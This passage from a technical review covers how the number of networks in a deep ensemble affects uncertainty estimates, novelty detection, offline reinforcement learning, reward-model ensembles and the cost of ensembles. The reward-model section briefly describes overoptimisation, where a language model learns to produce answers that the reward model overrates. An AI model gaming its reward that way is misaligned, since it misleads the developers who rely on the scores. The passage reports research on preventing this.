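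Kirsch proposed a possible explanation in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (posted 2024, published 2025). A large network may contain many partly separate subnetworks and average their outputs internally. Two large networks would then agree more than two small ones, just as two averages agree more than two single measurements.

To test this idea, Kirsch built ensembles whose members were themselves ensembles. In one experiment, each member was the average of several networks trained to fit a simple curve. As these inner ensembles grew, the disagreement between them collapsed. He found a similar decline in ordinary networks as he made them wider, which is consistent with internal averaging but doesn't prove that averaging caused it.

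The effect on the variance is easy to calculate. If each member averages *n* networks whose outputs have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance between members is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If the networks are independent, the correlation ρ between their scores is zero, and averaging ten of them cuts the variance to a tenth. Subnetworks inside one large network share training and often layers, so their scores are probably correlated, and averaging can't reduce the variance below ρσ², where σ² is the variance of a single subnetwork's score.

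Averaging within each member can hide disagreement without changing the ensemble's prediction. In the earlier population, 90% of networks are certain of class A and 10% are certain of class B. If each member is a single network, total entropy is 0.325 nats for an infinite ensemble, and all of it is disagreement. If each member averages ten of these networks, total entropy is still 0.325, but disagreement falls to 0.059. The other 0.267 becomes average member entropy, because most members give some probability to both classes.

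Detection gets worse if disagreement shrinks more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. This could happen if the subnetworks are less correlated on unfamiliar inputs, because averaging would then cancel more of the differences between them. If disagreement shrank by the same factor on every input, the AUROC would not change.

Internal averaging also can't explain all the measurements. By itself, it should raise the members' average entropy as their disagreement falls. But in the tests by Christensen and colleagues, entropy and disagreement both fell as the networks grew, and detection improved.

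The evidence on detection is mixed. Kobayashi, von Oswald and Grewe (2021), in *On the reversed bias-variance tradeoff in deep ensembles*, found that when members already have far more parameters than they need to fit the training data, making them larger or training them longer can worsen the ensemble's predictions, calibration and out-of-distribution detection. They therefore suggest stopping training early. Christensen and colleagues chose their training lengths based on when validation performance levelled off, which may partly explain why their larger networks did better.

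In language models, disagreement also shrinks with size, but the shared error shrinks faster. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models of different sizes in several families, mostly in pairs, and corrected for the small number of members. In one family trained on web text, a model with ten times as many parameters has about 31% less disagreement and 42% less shared error, according to their fitted curves. Disagreement therefore accounts for a larger share of the remaining error in larger models.

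Estimating that share requires estimating how unpredictable the text itself is, because even a perfect model can't always guess the next word. The fitted share depends on this second estimate, and for some values of it the share grows only slowly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how far the smaller models' predictions were from the best available ones, using a much larger model as the reference. Among the larger public models, disagreement predicted this gap better than entropy did.

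They didn't test how well disagreement separates familiar from unfamiliar text. Disagreement was higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, which is promising. But familiar text can also cause disagreement if it is difficult, so a higher average doesn't establish that disagreement would be a good detector.

### The case for ensembles, and its limits

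In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Anchit Jain and Stephen Bates prove that, under certain assumptions, one can estimate the uncertainty about the best model that remains after seeing the training data by retraining on many reweighted versions of that data. A deep ensemble measures only the part of this uncertainty that comes from randomness in training. Disagreement among its members is therefore a good substitute for the total if the part that comes from the data sample is small.

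The experiments covered four classification tasks. The ImageNet experiment used ensembles of ten and required 110 networks in total. The other three tasks each used ensembles of 25 and required 650 networks. For each quantity, the table shows the slope of a line fitted across test inputs, comparing that quantity with the part due to training randomness.

| Task | Effect of data sampling | Disagreement of an ordinary deep ensemble | Rank correlation of disagreement with training randomness |
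|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| News articles | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Training randomness contributed more than data sampling in every task, although the difference was much smaller for skin lesions, which had only 900 training images. The ordinary ensembles also ranked inputs in nearly the same order as the estimate of training randomness. That estimate averages over many separately trained ensembles, so the high correlations suggest that rankings from 10 or 25 members are fairly repeatable across a whole test set, but they don't show how much a single input's score would change.

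Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce the uncertainty of predictions more than collecting extra data. This is reasonable for inputs like those in the training set, where averaging removes much of the variation between networks. But that doesn't mean a larger ensemble will recognise unfamiliar inputs. Their experiments included no out-of-distribution data, and reweighting existing examples can't show how the networks would have changed if the training set had included a new kind of input.

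Their theory points to a problem for novelty detection. If the network design can represent the true relationship and the data determine its parameters uniquely, disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. This holds for any fixed input, including an unfamiliar one, so with enough familiar data the networks would agree everywhere.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that uncertainty about a model's parameters is different from novelty, because out-of-distribution inputs would still exist even if learning the correct parameters eliminated that uncertainty. The paper finds that the uncertainty became less useful for detection as the amount of familiar data increased, though it shows this with an approximate Bayesian method, not a deep ensemble.

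Real training data often don't determine what a network should do on inputs unlike them. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simple example with two kinds of input. All the training inputs are of the first kind, and their labels are random coin flips. All inputs of the second kind share one label, but the training data don't show whether it is 0 or 1. The uncertainty about that label stays at ln 2 nats no matter how many examples of the first kind are added, but a single example of the second kind would remove it.

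Disagreement between ensemble members may not measure how uncertain an input's label is. Young considers predictors trained across many datasets until they learn the best possible prediction, which for some inputs is 50–50. The predictors all predict 50–50 on those inputs, so disagreement falls to zero although the label is still unknown. Total entropy would be at its maximum of ln 2, so in this case the choice of score matters more than the number of members.

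Young's other result is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members all fit one fixed dataset. For a linear model that fits its training data exactly, the variance between members on a new input *x* is

$$\alpha^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2 ,$$

where α sets the size of the random starting weights and $P_N x$ is the part of the input that the training inputs don't constrain. Training leaves the weights in those directions at their random starting values. Doubling α therefore quadruples the variance, even though the members still fit the same data and know nothing more or less about the new input.

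Changing α rescales every input's disagreement score by the same factor. This is a serious objection to reading disagreement as an amount of missing knowledge, but a weaker one to using it as a detector, because the rescaling doesn't affect the AUROC. An input that differs from the training data in a direction the data doesn't constrain gets a positive score, and adding members makes that score steadier. But an unfamiliar input that is a weighted sum of training inputs has a true variance of zero, so the members of even an infinite ensemble would agree on it.

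## Why do some applications use three models and others hundreds?

Published ensembles range from three networks to 500, and much of the difference comes from how their designers use the outputs. Adding networks mainly makes an average or a measure of spread more stable, but if the designers take the lowest output, each added network either leaves the result unchanged or lowers it.

### Taking the lowest estimate

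The ensembles of 500 come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to act from recorded data, without trying actions itself. A Q-network estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given situation. Training moves each estimate towards the recorded reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. A second network, the policy, learns to choose actions with high estimates.

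The Q-network's estimates are partly guesswork for actions that the data don't cover, and the policy learns to prefer the actions whose estimates are too high. Those inflated estimates then enter the training targets for earlier steps, so the error spreads. An agent that learns only from recorded data can't discover the mistake by trying those actions.

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, train *N* Q-networks and value each action by the lowest of the *N* estimates. Their method, SAC-N, extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that uses the lower of two estimates. Leaving out a term that rewards varied behaviour, the training target is

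$$y = r+\gamma\,\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s',a'),$$

where *r* is the recorded reward, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, *s′* is the next situation and *a′* is the action that the policy would choose there.

All *N* networks train towards this same target, so they are less independent than the members of an ordinary deep ensemble. But they start from different random weights, and training brings their estimates closer together only for recorded actions. The minimum of their estimates is therefore close to the average for a familiar action and well below it for an unfamiliar one.

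If the *N* estimates are independent Gaussian values with standard deviation σ, their expected minimum lies $c_N\sigma$ below the mean, where $c_N$ grows with *N*. The table shows this for a familiar action, with a mean estimate of 100 and σ = 1, and an unfamiliar one, with a mean of 110 and σ = 6.

| Networks (*N*) | $c_N$ | Expected minimum, familiar action | Expected minimum, unfamiliar action |
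|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 98.8 | 103.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 98.5 | 100.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 97.0 | 91.8 |

The agent tends to choose the unfamiliar action with ten networks and the familiar one with 50. The averages and spreads are the same in every row, so the number of networks, *N*, is controlling how cautious the agent is.

Adding networks makes the minimum steadier, but slowly. Its standard deviation falls from 0.67σ with five networks to 0.37σ with 500, while the standard error of an average falls from 0.45σ to 0.04σ. Subtracting about three times the measured standard deviation of ten networks from their mean would give the same average penalty as the minimum of 500. The result would be about twice as noisy, because ten networks give only a rough estimate of the spread.

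Extra caution can lower performance. An and colleagues also added networks to conservative Q-learning (CQL), which already lowers its estimates for unfamiliar actions by other means. On one task, CQL's score fell from 61.9 with two networks to 43.7 with 100.

### Why one simulated robot needed hundreds

That task uses the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert policy that learned by acting. The recorded data came from a policy about a third as good as the expert. Ordinary SAC, with two networks, scored 0.8, while SAC-N with 500 networks scored 100.3.

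SAC-N needed 200 to 500 networks on the hopper datasets collected from fixed policies. These figures are coarse because An and colleagues tried no sizes between 200 and 500. On datasets that recorded a policy's attempts throughout its training, five or fewer networks were enough, even for the hopper. Those datasets probably contain a wider range of actions, so fewer actions fall outside the data.

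Independent errors wouldn't explain why some applications need hundreds of networks. The lowest of *N* estimates is too high only if all of them are. If each network independently overrates half of all unfamiliar actions, five networks will all overrate 1 action in 32. A policy that searches 1,000 such actions will find about 31 that all five overrate, so five networks are too few. With 20 networks, the expected number is 0.001.

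The networks' errors are not independent, however, and An and colleagues trace the problem to the slopes of their estimates. Suppose that the networks agree on the value of a recorded action *a*. If the policy moves a small distance *k* away from it in direction *w*, the variance between their estimates is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}_j\big[Q_j(a+kw)\big]\approx k^2\,w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_g\,w,$$

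where $\Sigma_g$ is the covariance matrix of the networks' slopes at *a*. If the slopes are nearly the same along *w*, the variance is close to zero, and the policy can move away from the data in that direction with almost no penalty.

They also prove a bound. Scale every slope to length 1, and suppose that the cosine similarity of every pair is at least 1 − ε. For actions described by *d* numbers, there is then a direction in which the variance is at most

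$$\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{k^2\varepsilon}{d}.$$

With ten networks, *d* = 3 and ε = 0.1, the standard deviation in that direction is at most 0.17*k*. Adding networks barely changes the first factor. More networks probably help mainly by raising the chance that at least one has a different slope, since one low estimate is enough to lower the minimum.

### Fewer networks for the same task

If similar slopes are the problem, training the networks to have different slopes should help. An and colleagues did this with the Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC), which adds a penalty on the cosine similarity between slopes. They report that EDAC needs fewer than 50 networks on the hopper tasks, although the hopper runs behind their main results used 50. With 50 networks, the score on the hopper task above was 7.3 without the penalty and 101.6 with it.

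In the earlier language-model experiment, a training term that rewarded differences worked less well because it made the individual members worse. EDAC changes the slopes of the estimates at recorded actions but leaves the estimates there close together. On a walking robot, the networks' standard deviation was 1.2 on recorded actions and 10.5 on random ones. When the researchers directly rewarded differences between the estimates instead, the strongest setting raised these standard deviations to 10.6 and 15.1, and the robot hardly learned to walk.

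EDAC's similarity penalty can also lower scores. A moderate penalty cut the score from 25.3 to 6.7 on hopper data from random behaviour, and the strongest penalty cut it from 101 to 21 on one of the replay datasets.

Changing the training settings can also reduce the number of networks needed. In *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) kept SAC-N's design but trained on batches of 10,000 recorded steps instead of 256, with a higher learning rate. They needed at most 50 networks. Across nine datasets, their average score was 93.4, compared with 92.6 for the original SAC-N, and training took a third to a quarter of the time on average. Memory use didn't fall, because the larger batches took up as much memory as the extra networks had.

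Nikulin and colleagues explain that disagreement on random actions keeps growing for a long time during training, while disagreement on recorded actions levels off. Larger batches speed up that growth. When they trained ordinary SAC-N for ten million steps instead of one million, it reached a similar ratio between the two kinds of disagreement with the same number of networks. Some of the original 500 networks were therefore probably making up for a penalty that had not finished growing.

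In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) question SAC-N's use of the lowest value estimate in the ensemble. SAC-N takes this minimum separately for each action, so it can combine low values from different networks into a set that no single network predicts. For example, if one network values two actions at 10 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 10, a policy that chooses between the actions at random is worth 5 according to either network. SAC-N values both actions at 0, so its estimate for the same policy is 0.

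Their alternative computes the mean and covariance of the estimates, draws an ellipsoid around the plausible combinations of values, and uses the worst combination inside it. A separate setting determines how much the ellipsoid covers, usually 90% of the sampled estimates, so more caution no longer requires a larger *N*.

Using the ellipsoid helped most when data were scarce. In a simulated moon landing with 1,000 recorded steps, SAC-N scored 69 and the ensemble with the ellipsoid scored 97, on a scale where a reference policy scores 100. A version that produces the ellipsoid from a single network also scored 97. With 100,000 recorded steps, SAC-N scored 98, the ensemble with the ellipsoid 104, and the single-network version 106.

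SAC-N also did worse than both alternatives on five Atari games. But Chenreddy and Delage tested only tasks in which the agent picks from a fixed list of actions. The hopper's actions vary continuously, so it is still unknown whether one network could replace hundreds on that task.

### Reward models: three, four or five

Language-model developers face a similar problem on a different scale. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. After a while this leads to overoptimisation, where the scores keep rising but the answers get worse, because the language model has learned to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

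Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent overoptimization. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers and measure the true quality of every answer. In some tests, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels. The five models started from the same pretrained network but had different random scoring layers and data orders.

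One study compared three ways of combining scores from five models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest combined score. This selection favors answers whose scores are too high by mistake. If the scoring errors were independent and Gaussian, the largest of 12,500 would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, even though most errors would be small.

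With the flipped labels, this search eventually made the answers worse when it used the average score, but not when it used either of the cautious scores. A single reward model that scores an answer too high can raise the average, but it can raise the minimum only if its score would otherwise have been the lowest.

The reward models also disagreed more as the language model trained on their scores. With correct labels, the variance between them almost tripled when the language model trained on their average score, but rose only slightly when the score included a variance penalty. Training on the average had moved the language model towards answers that the reward models disagreed about.

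Coste and colleagues found that performance improved noticeably between three and four reward models but was usually very similar with four and five. They concluded that four or five were likely to work best and expected diminishing returns beyond that.

*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) uses ensembles of three, citing Coste and colleagues as having found no gains from four or five. But Coste and colleagues report a noticeable gap between three and four. Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that too many scoring layers could add more noise than useful variety. Their main comparison held the size at three and found that three scoring layers on one shared network worked about as well as three full reward models, so it isn't evidence that three is the best number.

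Reward-model ensembles probably need fewer members because other parts of the training limit the damage from scoring errors. Unlike Q-networks, reward models aren't trained on their own estimates. Developers also usually penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the 2023 experiments, a small penalty prevented overoptimisation when combined with either cautious score. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

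### Simulated atoms: one check at a time

Materials scientists train networks to predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them, because quantum-mechanical calculations are too slow for large simulations. They use disagreement between networks to find structures that the training data don't cover. They can then run the slow calculation on those structures and add the results to the training data.

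*Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (Lortaraprasert, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) uses five networks to score atomic structures. That is one fewer than the minimum of six that *Uncertainty estimation for molecular dynamics and sampling* recommended for some later calculations. The networks' outputs give a variance for the force on each atom, and researchers usually take the mean or maximum over all atoms as the structure's score.

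Taking the maximum variance across atoms again makes the score sensitive to extremes, this time because larger simulations include more atoms. In familiar materials, the highest variance rose with the number of atoms, but in a nickel–aluminium crystal with one atom missing, it stayed roughly flat. A large intact crystal could therefore score as high as a small defective one. Taking the mean avoided this rise but diluted the defect's effect, since one missing atom affects a smaller share of a larger crystal.

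A small ensemble can make the drift worse. Under the chi-squared law, a five-member ensemble overestimates the variance by a factor of more than 3.3 for one atom in a hundred and more than 4.6 for one in a thousand. With 20 members, the factor for one atom in a thousand is 2.3.

More networks would not remove the whole effect, because sampling noise is not its only cause. In tests on ice and water, the highest-variance atoms in larger structures also had larger force errors and more unusual surroundings. A single-network score based on comparing two ways of predicting the forces showed the same drift.

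Even these correct warnings weren't very useful for improving the networks. When Lortaraprasert and colleagues added intact crystals of 500 atoms to the training data, the highest variance barely changed. Adding small crystals with missing atoms reduced the highest variance on defective crystals about a hundred times as much. Researchers who use a fixed threshold can therefore end up running computationally demanding calculations on structures that barely improve the networks.

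Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, used 100 models per ensemble, enough to reduce the standard error of a variance estimate to about 14%. They compared four kinds of ensemble, including separately trained networks with different starting weights. The training data covered three forms of carbon (graphene, graphite and diamond), and the tests included compressing and stretching the crystals by up to 10%.

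For graphene and graphite, predictions were good near the normal atomic spacing. Under strong compression or stretching the errors grew, but in many cases disagreement among the models did not grow as fast. The results for diamond were worse. Most of the reference energies lay outside the ensembles' one-standard-deviation range, and when the crystal was stretched, the predicted energy flattened out instead of rising. Disagreement stayed low despite these errors.

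An analysis of the atoms' surroundings showed that the diamond structures in this test hardly overlapped with the training data, so all the models had to extrapolate. That may explain the missing warning, which sampling noise can't account for in an ensemble of 100 models. Even on familiar structures, Kurniawan and colleagues found that disagreement correlated only weakly with error for most ensemble types. The correlation was strongest for bagging, but its disagreement was often too small compared with its errors, especially for forces.

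### The price of a missed warning

When disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs, the number of networks needed also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose the networks' outputs are Gaussian and have four times the variance on unfamiliar structures that they have on familiar ones. With a threshold that falsely flags 5% of familiar structures, five networks miss 33% of the unfamiliar ones and 20 miss about 1%.

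Lowering the threshold can also bring the five networks' miss rate down to 1%, but they then flag 88% of familiar structures. Checking these may take less compute than training 15 more networks if each check is quick, but if each one is a long quantum-mechanical calculation, the larger ensemble soon saves more compute than its extra training used.

During training, an offline reinforcement-learning agent can't check what would have happened if it had taken an unrecorded action. A false alarm makes it reject a good action without trying it, while a miss can introduce an error that spreads through its later estimates. Its designers therefore have more reason to penalize unfamiliar actions heavily, whether they use hundreds of networks or a different score.

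## What does each extra model cost, and how can an ensemble be made cheaper?

Each full member of a deep ensemble adds a training run, a set of stored weights and one more prediction on every input, so training compute, storage and prediction compute all grow in proportion to *M*, the number of members. Waiting time doesn't have to grow, because the members can run in parallel on separate processors.

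Suppose that one network takes 10 hours to train on one graphics processor (GPU), fills 100 megabytes and needs 20 milliseconds per input.

| Members (*M*) | Training (GPU-hours) | Storage | Prediction time, one GPU in total | Prediction time, one GPU per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 MB | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| 5 | 50 | 500 MB | 100 ms | 20 ms |
| 10 | 100 | 1 GB | 200 ms | 20 ms |
| 20 | 200 | 2 GB | 400 ms | 20 ms |

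Each member is trained once but has to run on every input. In this example, training a member takes as much GPU time as 1.8 million of its predictions. A hospital that scores 200 scans a day would need almost 25 years to make that many predictions per member, so most of its GPU time goes to training. A camera that records 25 frames a second reaches that number in 20 hours, and a single GPU can't run five members in the 40 milliseconds between frames.

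Memory can also limit the size of an ensemble. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) points out that engineers must either fit all the members into one GPU's memory or spread them over several GPUs, which also speeds up prediction.

Small networks may not need these savings, because when training is quick, adding members is easier than looking for a more efficient design. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025), a study of simulated atoms, reports that training five networks on the larger dataset took 1.3 hours in total on one GPU. One of the Bayesian networks it compared them with took 1.2 hours by itself.

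### Sharing the early layers

A network's early layers turn the raw input into features, and its last layers turn the features into a prediction. *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2019) trained one complete network, froze its early layers (the trunk), and trained several new copies of the last layers. Each copy started from its own random weights and used the whole training set. For a new input, the trunk runs once and only the last layers run *M* times.

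If the trunk does a share *s* of one network's computation, the cost of *M* members, measured in full networks, is

$$s + M(1-s).$$

If the shared trunk accounts for 90% of a network's computation, ten members take as much computation as 1.9 separate networks, and twenty take as much as 2.9. Valdenegro-Toro counted arithmetic operations and found that full ensembles needed 1.5 to 2.5 times as many as sub-ensembles for ResNet-20, and 5 to 15 times as many for a simpler image network.

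He also trained both kinds of ensemble on house numbers and used total entropy to detect CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Members | AUROC, sub-ensemble | AUROC, full ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.655 | 0.787 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.994 |
| 15 | 0.973 | 0.996 |

With 15 members, the sub-ensemble came within 2.3 points of the full ensemble. But it ranked 2.7% of pairs wrongly, compared with 0.4% for 15 full networks and 1.4% for five. Fifteen sub-members may still be worthwhile, since with the simpler network's speed-ups they take only as long as one to three full networks.

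A sub-ensemble with one member is a complete network, so both entries in the top row describe the same kind of model. They still differ by 13 points, which suggests that the results are noisy. The gain from one member to five is also far larger than in the tests of full ensembles described earlier, and a single network that happened to score poorly could account for part of it.

Random variation in training the shared trunk affects every member of a sub-ensemble. When Valdenegro-Toro repeated the whole procedure ten times, runs whose first network made more errors also produced worse sub-ensembles. Adding more copies of the last layers can't average out this variation, because they all receive the same features.

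### How many members count as independent?

Sharing layers makes the members' outputs correlated, so averaging cancels less of their variation, as with the subnetworks inside one large network. If every pair of members has correlation ρ across complete retrainings, the average of *M* members is only as steady as the average of

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

fully independent networks. The table gives this number.

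| Correlation (ρ) | 5 members | 10 members | 20 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of cheap members gives an average no steadier than that of two separately trained networks.

Disagreement is affected differently, because the sample variance of correlated members estimates (1 − ρ)σ² instead of σ², the variance across complete retrainings. Adding members makes the estimate more precise but still leaves out the variation that would come from retraining the trunk. A sub-ensemble can therefore give very similar disagreement scores with 20 and 40 members, and quite different ones after a complete retraining.

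This shortfall wouldn't change how inputs rank if ρ were the same for every input. But the trunk may map an unfamiliar input to nearly the same features as a familiar one. Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, call this feature collapse and note that no variety in the last layers can undo it.

One study tested an extreme form of sharing, in which the members are single output layers, or heads, on one frozen network, here a small image classifier trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Heads with different weights can still compute nearly the same function. After a penalty had made the heads' weights very different, the variance between their predictions on familiar images was 0.00005, compared with 0.0221 for ten separate networks.

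Gillis and Spadon then gave each head a small extra layer and penalised correlation between the outputs of those layers. The variance rose to 0.0093, about 42% of the full ensemble's. More disagreement on familiar images isn't useful in itself, but detection also improved. With 32 heads on a frozen ResNet-18, the AUROC rose from 0.892 to 0.912 for house numbers and from 0.843 to 0.858 for the five excluded CIFAR-10 classes. On a larger network, the change didn't make the excluded classes easier to detect.

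### New heads for a large pretrained model

Multiple output heads are most useful when the shared part of the model is too large to train repeatedly. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (Beck, Simko and colleagues, 2025) starts with MACE-MP-0, a general-purpose model that predicts energies and forces for a wide range of materials. Its original training took 2,600 GPU-hours, so eight independent copies would have taken about 20,800.

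Instead, they froze the model and attached eight new heads, which added about 15,000 parameters, less than 0.2% of the total. Training the heads took 37 hours on one newer GPU. Each head trained on its own 1,000 structures. They chose these 8,000 from the original 146,000, mostly because the heads disagreed about them.

Training the heads on separate data made them more varied. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling the data made full networks worse, but heads on a shared model start with much less variety, so the trade-off between variety and accuracy is different. In tests on smaller models, heads trained on overlapping data disagreed less than heads trained on separate data, but their predictions were slightly more accurate.

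Predicting an energy with each head and calculating the spread takes almost no extra computation. Forces take more because the software derives them with a backward pass through the network. One pass gives the average force, but the spread requires a separate pass for each head.

For the smaller models, disagreement about forces tracked the errors almost as well with shared layers as with eight independent networks. With the large pretrained model, disagreement was occasionally low where the error was high. Beck and colleagues suspect that those structures were similar enough to training examples that all the heads responded alike. In another test, when they left one molecule out of the training data, disagreement was very low for some of its atoms, whose surroundings resembled those in other molecules.

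These tests measured how well disagreement predicts error, not how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar structures. They do show that separate training isn't always better on a fixed budget. When Beck and colleagues independently fine-tuned complete copies of the model with the same data and compute, the prediction error was about four times that of the original.

### Snapshot, batch and multi-input ensembles

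Three other designs produce several predictions from one training run. Thuy and Benoit compared them on images of industrial parts.

- **Snapshot ensembles** repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate while training one network, and save a copy of the weights each time the rate reaches its lowest point. Training costs the same as for one network, but storage and prediction still grow with *M*. Early copies tend to be varied but inaccurate, and later ones accurate but similar.
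- **Batch ensembles** share one large weight matrix *W* in each layer. Member *i* multiplies it, entry by entry, by a pattern built from two short vectors: $W_i = W\circ r_i s_i^{\mathsf T}$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, eight members need 1.016 million weights instead of 8 million.
- **Multi-input ensembles** give one network *M* inputs and *M* outputs. During training, the inputs are different images and each output learns to classify its own. At prediction time, all *M* inputs are copies of the same image, which gives *M* predictions in one pass.

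The classifier was a small network with about 81,000 parameters, trained on five parts. The table shows its accuracy on those parts and gives resource use as multiples of a single network's.

| Method | Members | Accuracy | Training time | Prediction time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 97.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 98.5% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 8 | 97.2% | 1 | 8 | 8 |
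| Batch ensemble | 8 | 98.7% | 1.85 | about 1.5 | about 1.1 |
| Multi-input ensemble | 3 | 96.6% | 1.5 | about 1.15 | about 1 |

To test detection, Thuy and Benoit mixed 1,500 images of the known parts with 3,000 images of ten new ones. They accepted only predictions with total entropy below a threshold and measured the percentage that were correct, counting every prediction on a new part as wrong. Accepting every prediction would give about 33%. With strict thresholds, the single network reached 45% and the deep ensemble 65%. The batch ensemble did better than the deep ensemble at every threshold, the multi-input ensemble did about as well, and the snapshot ensemble did worse.

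Even with a strict threshold, about a third of the deep ensemble's accepted predictions were wrong. Most of these errors must have been on new parts, since the ensemble misclassified only 1.5% of the known ones.

Ensemble size mattered more for detection than for accuracy. Reducing the deep ensemble from eight members to four barely changed its accuracy on known parts, from 98.53% to 98.51%. But the share of correct accepted predictions at strict thresholds fell by 5 to 8 points, and the batch ensemble lost a similar amount.

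### When the cheap members turn out alike

In that study, the batch ensemble gave a gain for little extra compute, but *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* found almost no benefit from it. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of house numbers, with four members in each ensemble. The AUROC was 0.893 for a single network, 0.888 for the batch ensemble and 0.924 for the deep ensemble. Average disagreement on the house numbers was 0.010 for the batch ensemble and 0.277 for the deep ensemble, so the batch ensemble's members made nearly identical predictions.

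The batch ensemble also saved little training time. It took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for a single network. Batch ensembles save storage, but every member still has to process every training image. The members can do this in parallel if the processor has spare capacity. There was probably enough for the tiny network in the industrial study, but less for ResNet-18.

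The short vectors' starting values may explain part of the difference in detection. Thuy and Benoit filled the vectors with random plus and minus signs, which flips the sign of about half the shared weights for each member. In the CIFAR-10 study, the vectors started as random numbers centred on 1, so the members began much closer together. The studies also used different data, networks and ensemble sizes, so this explanation is a guess.

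When the CIFAR-10 researchers let the batch members alter individual image filters more freely, the AUROC rose to 0.911, but accuracy fell from 93.8% to 93.1%. They attribute the better results in the method's original paper largely to bigger networks and longer training.

*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these designs on a vision transformer, a large image network, and proposes a new one. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, parallel units that relate parts of the image to one another. These are different from the output heads described above. The new method makes three copies of a trained network, removes different attention heads from each, fine-tunes the copies and merges them into one network. The table shows AUROC averaged over several unfamiliar datasets.

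| Method | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.844 | 0.855 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 0.855 | 0.861 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.843 | 0.863 |
| Multi-input ensemble | 0.836 | 0.881 |
| One network with attention heads removed | 0.857 | 0.898 |
| Merged ensemble of three such networks | 0.863 | 0.894 |

The batch and multi-input ensembles both did better than the deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, but neither improved on a single network on ImageNet. The members of a multi-input ensemble must split one network's capacity, which is probably harder with 1,000 classes than with 100.

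The merged ensemble took 1.07 times as long as a single network to make predictions, while the deep ensemble took almost three times as long. But one network with attention heads removed did nearly as well on ImageNet and slightly better on CIFAR-100. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing which heads to remove, not from having three members. That choice required validation data for testing uncertainty, which an engineer may not have.

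### Calling the other members only when needed

Unlike the designs so far, a cascade leaves the members unchanged. It reduces the compute needed for prediction by running most inputs through only one member. This works because an alarm is a yes-or-no decision, and if the first member's score is far from the threshold, the other members are unlikely to change the decision.

Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, describe a procedure that works as follows with two members:

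1. Using familiar validation data, choose an alarm threshold for the first member's score.
2. Mark a window around the threshold, for example from 10 percentiles below it to 10 above.
3. Run the first member on each new input. If its score falls outside the window, keep that score and stop.
4. If the score falls inside the window, run the second member and average the two scores.
5. Compare the final score with a new threshold, set using the whole cascade's scores on the validation data.

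If a share *q* of inputs goes on to the remaining members, the average cost per input, measured in full networks, is

$$1+q\,(M-1).$$

With five members and *q* = 20%, each prediction uses an average of 1.8 networks instead of 5. In the budget at the start of this section, that would reduce average prediction time on one GPU from 100 to 36 milliseconds. With *q* = 50%, the average rises to 3 networks, or 60 milliseconds.

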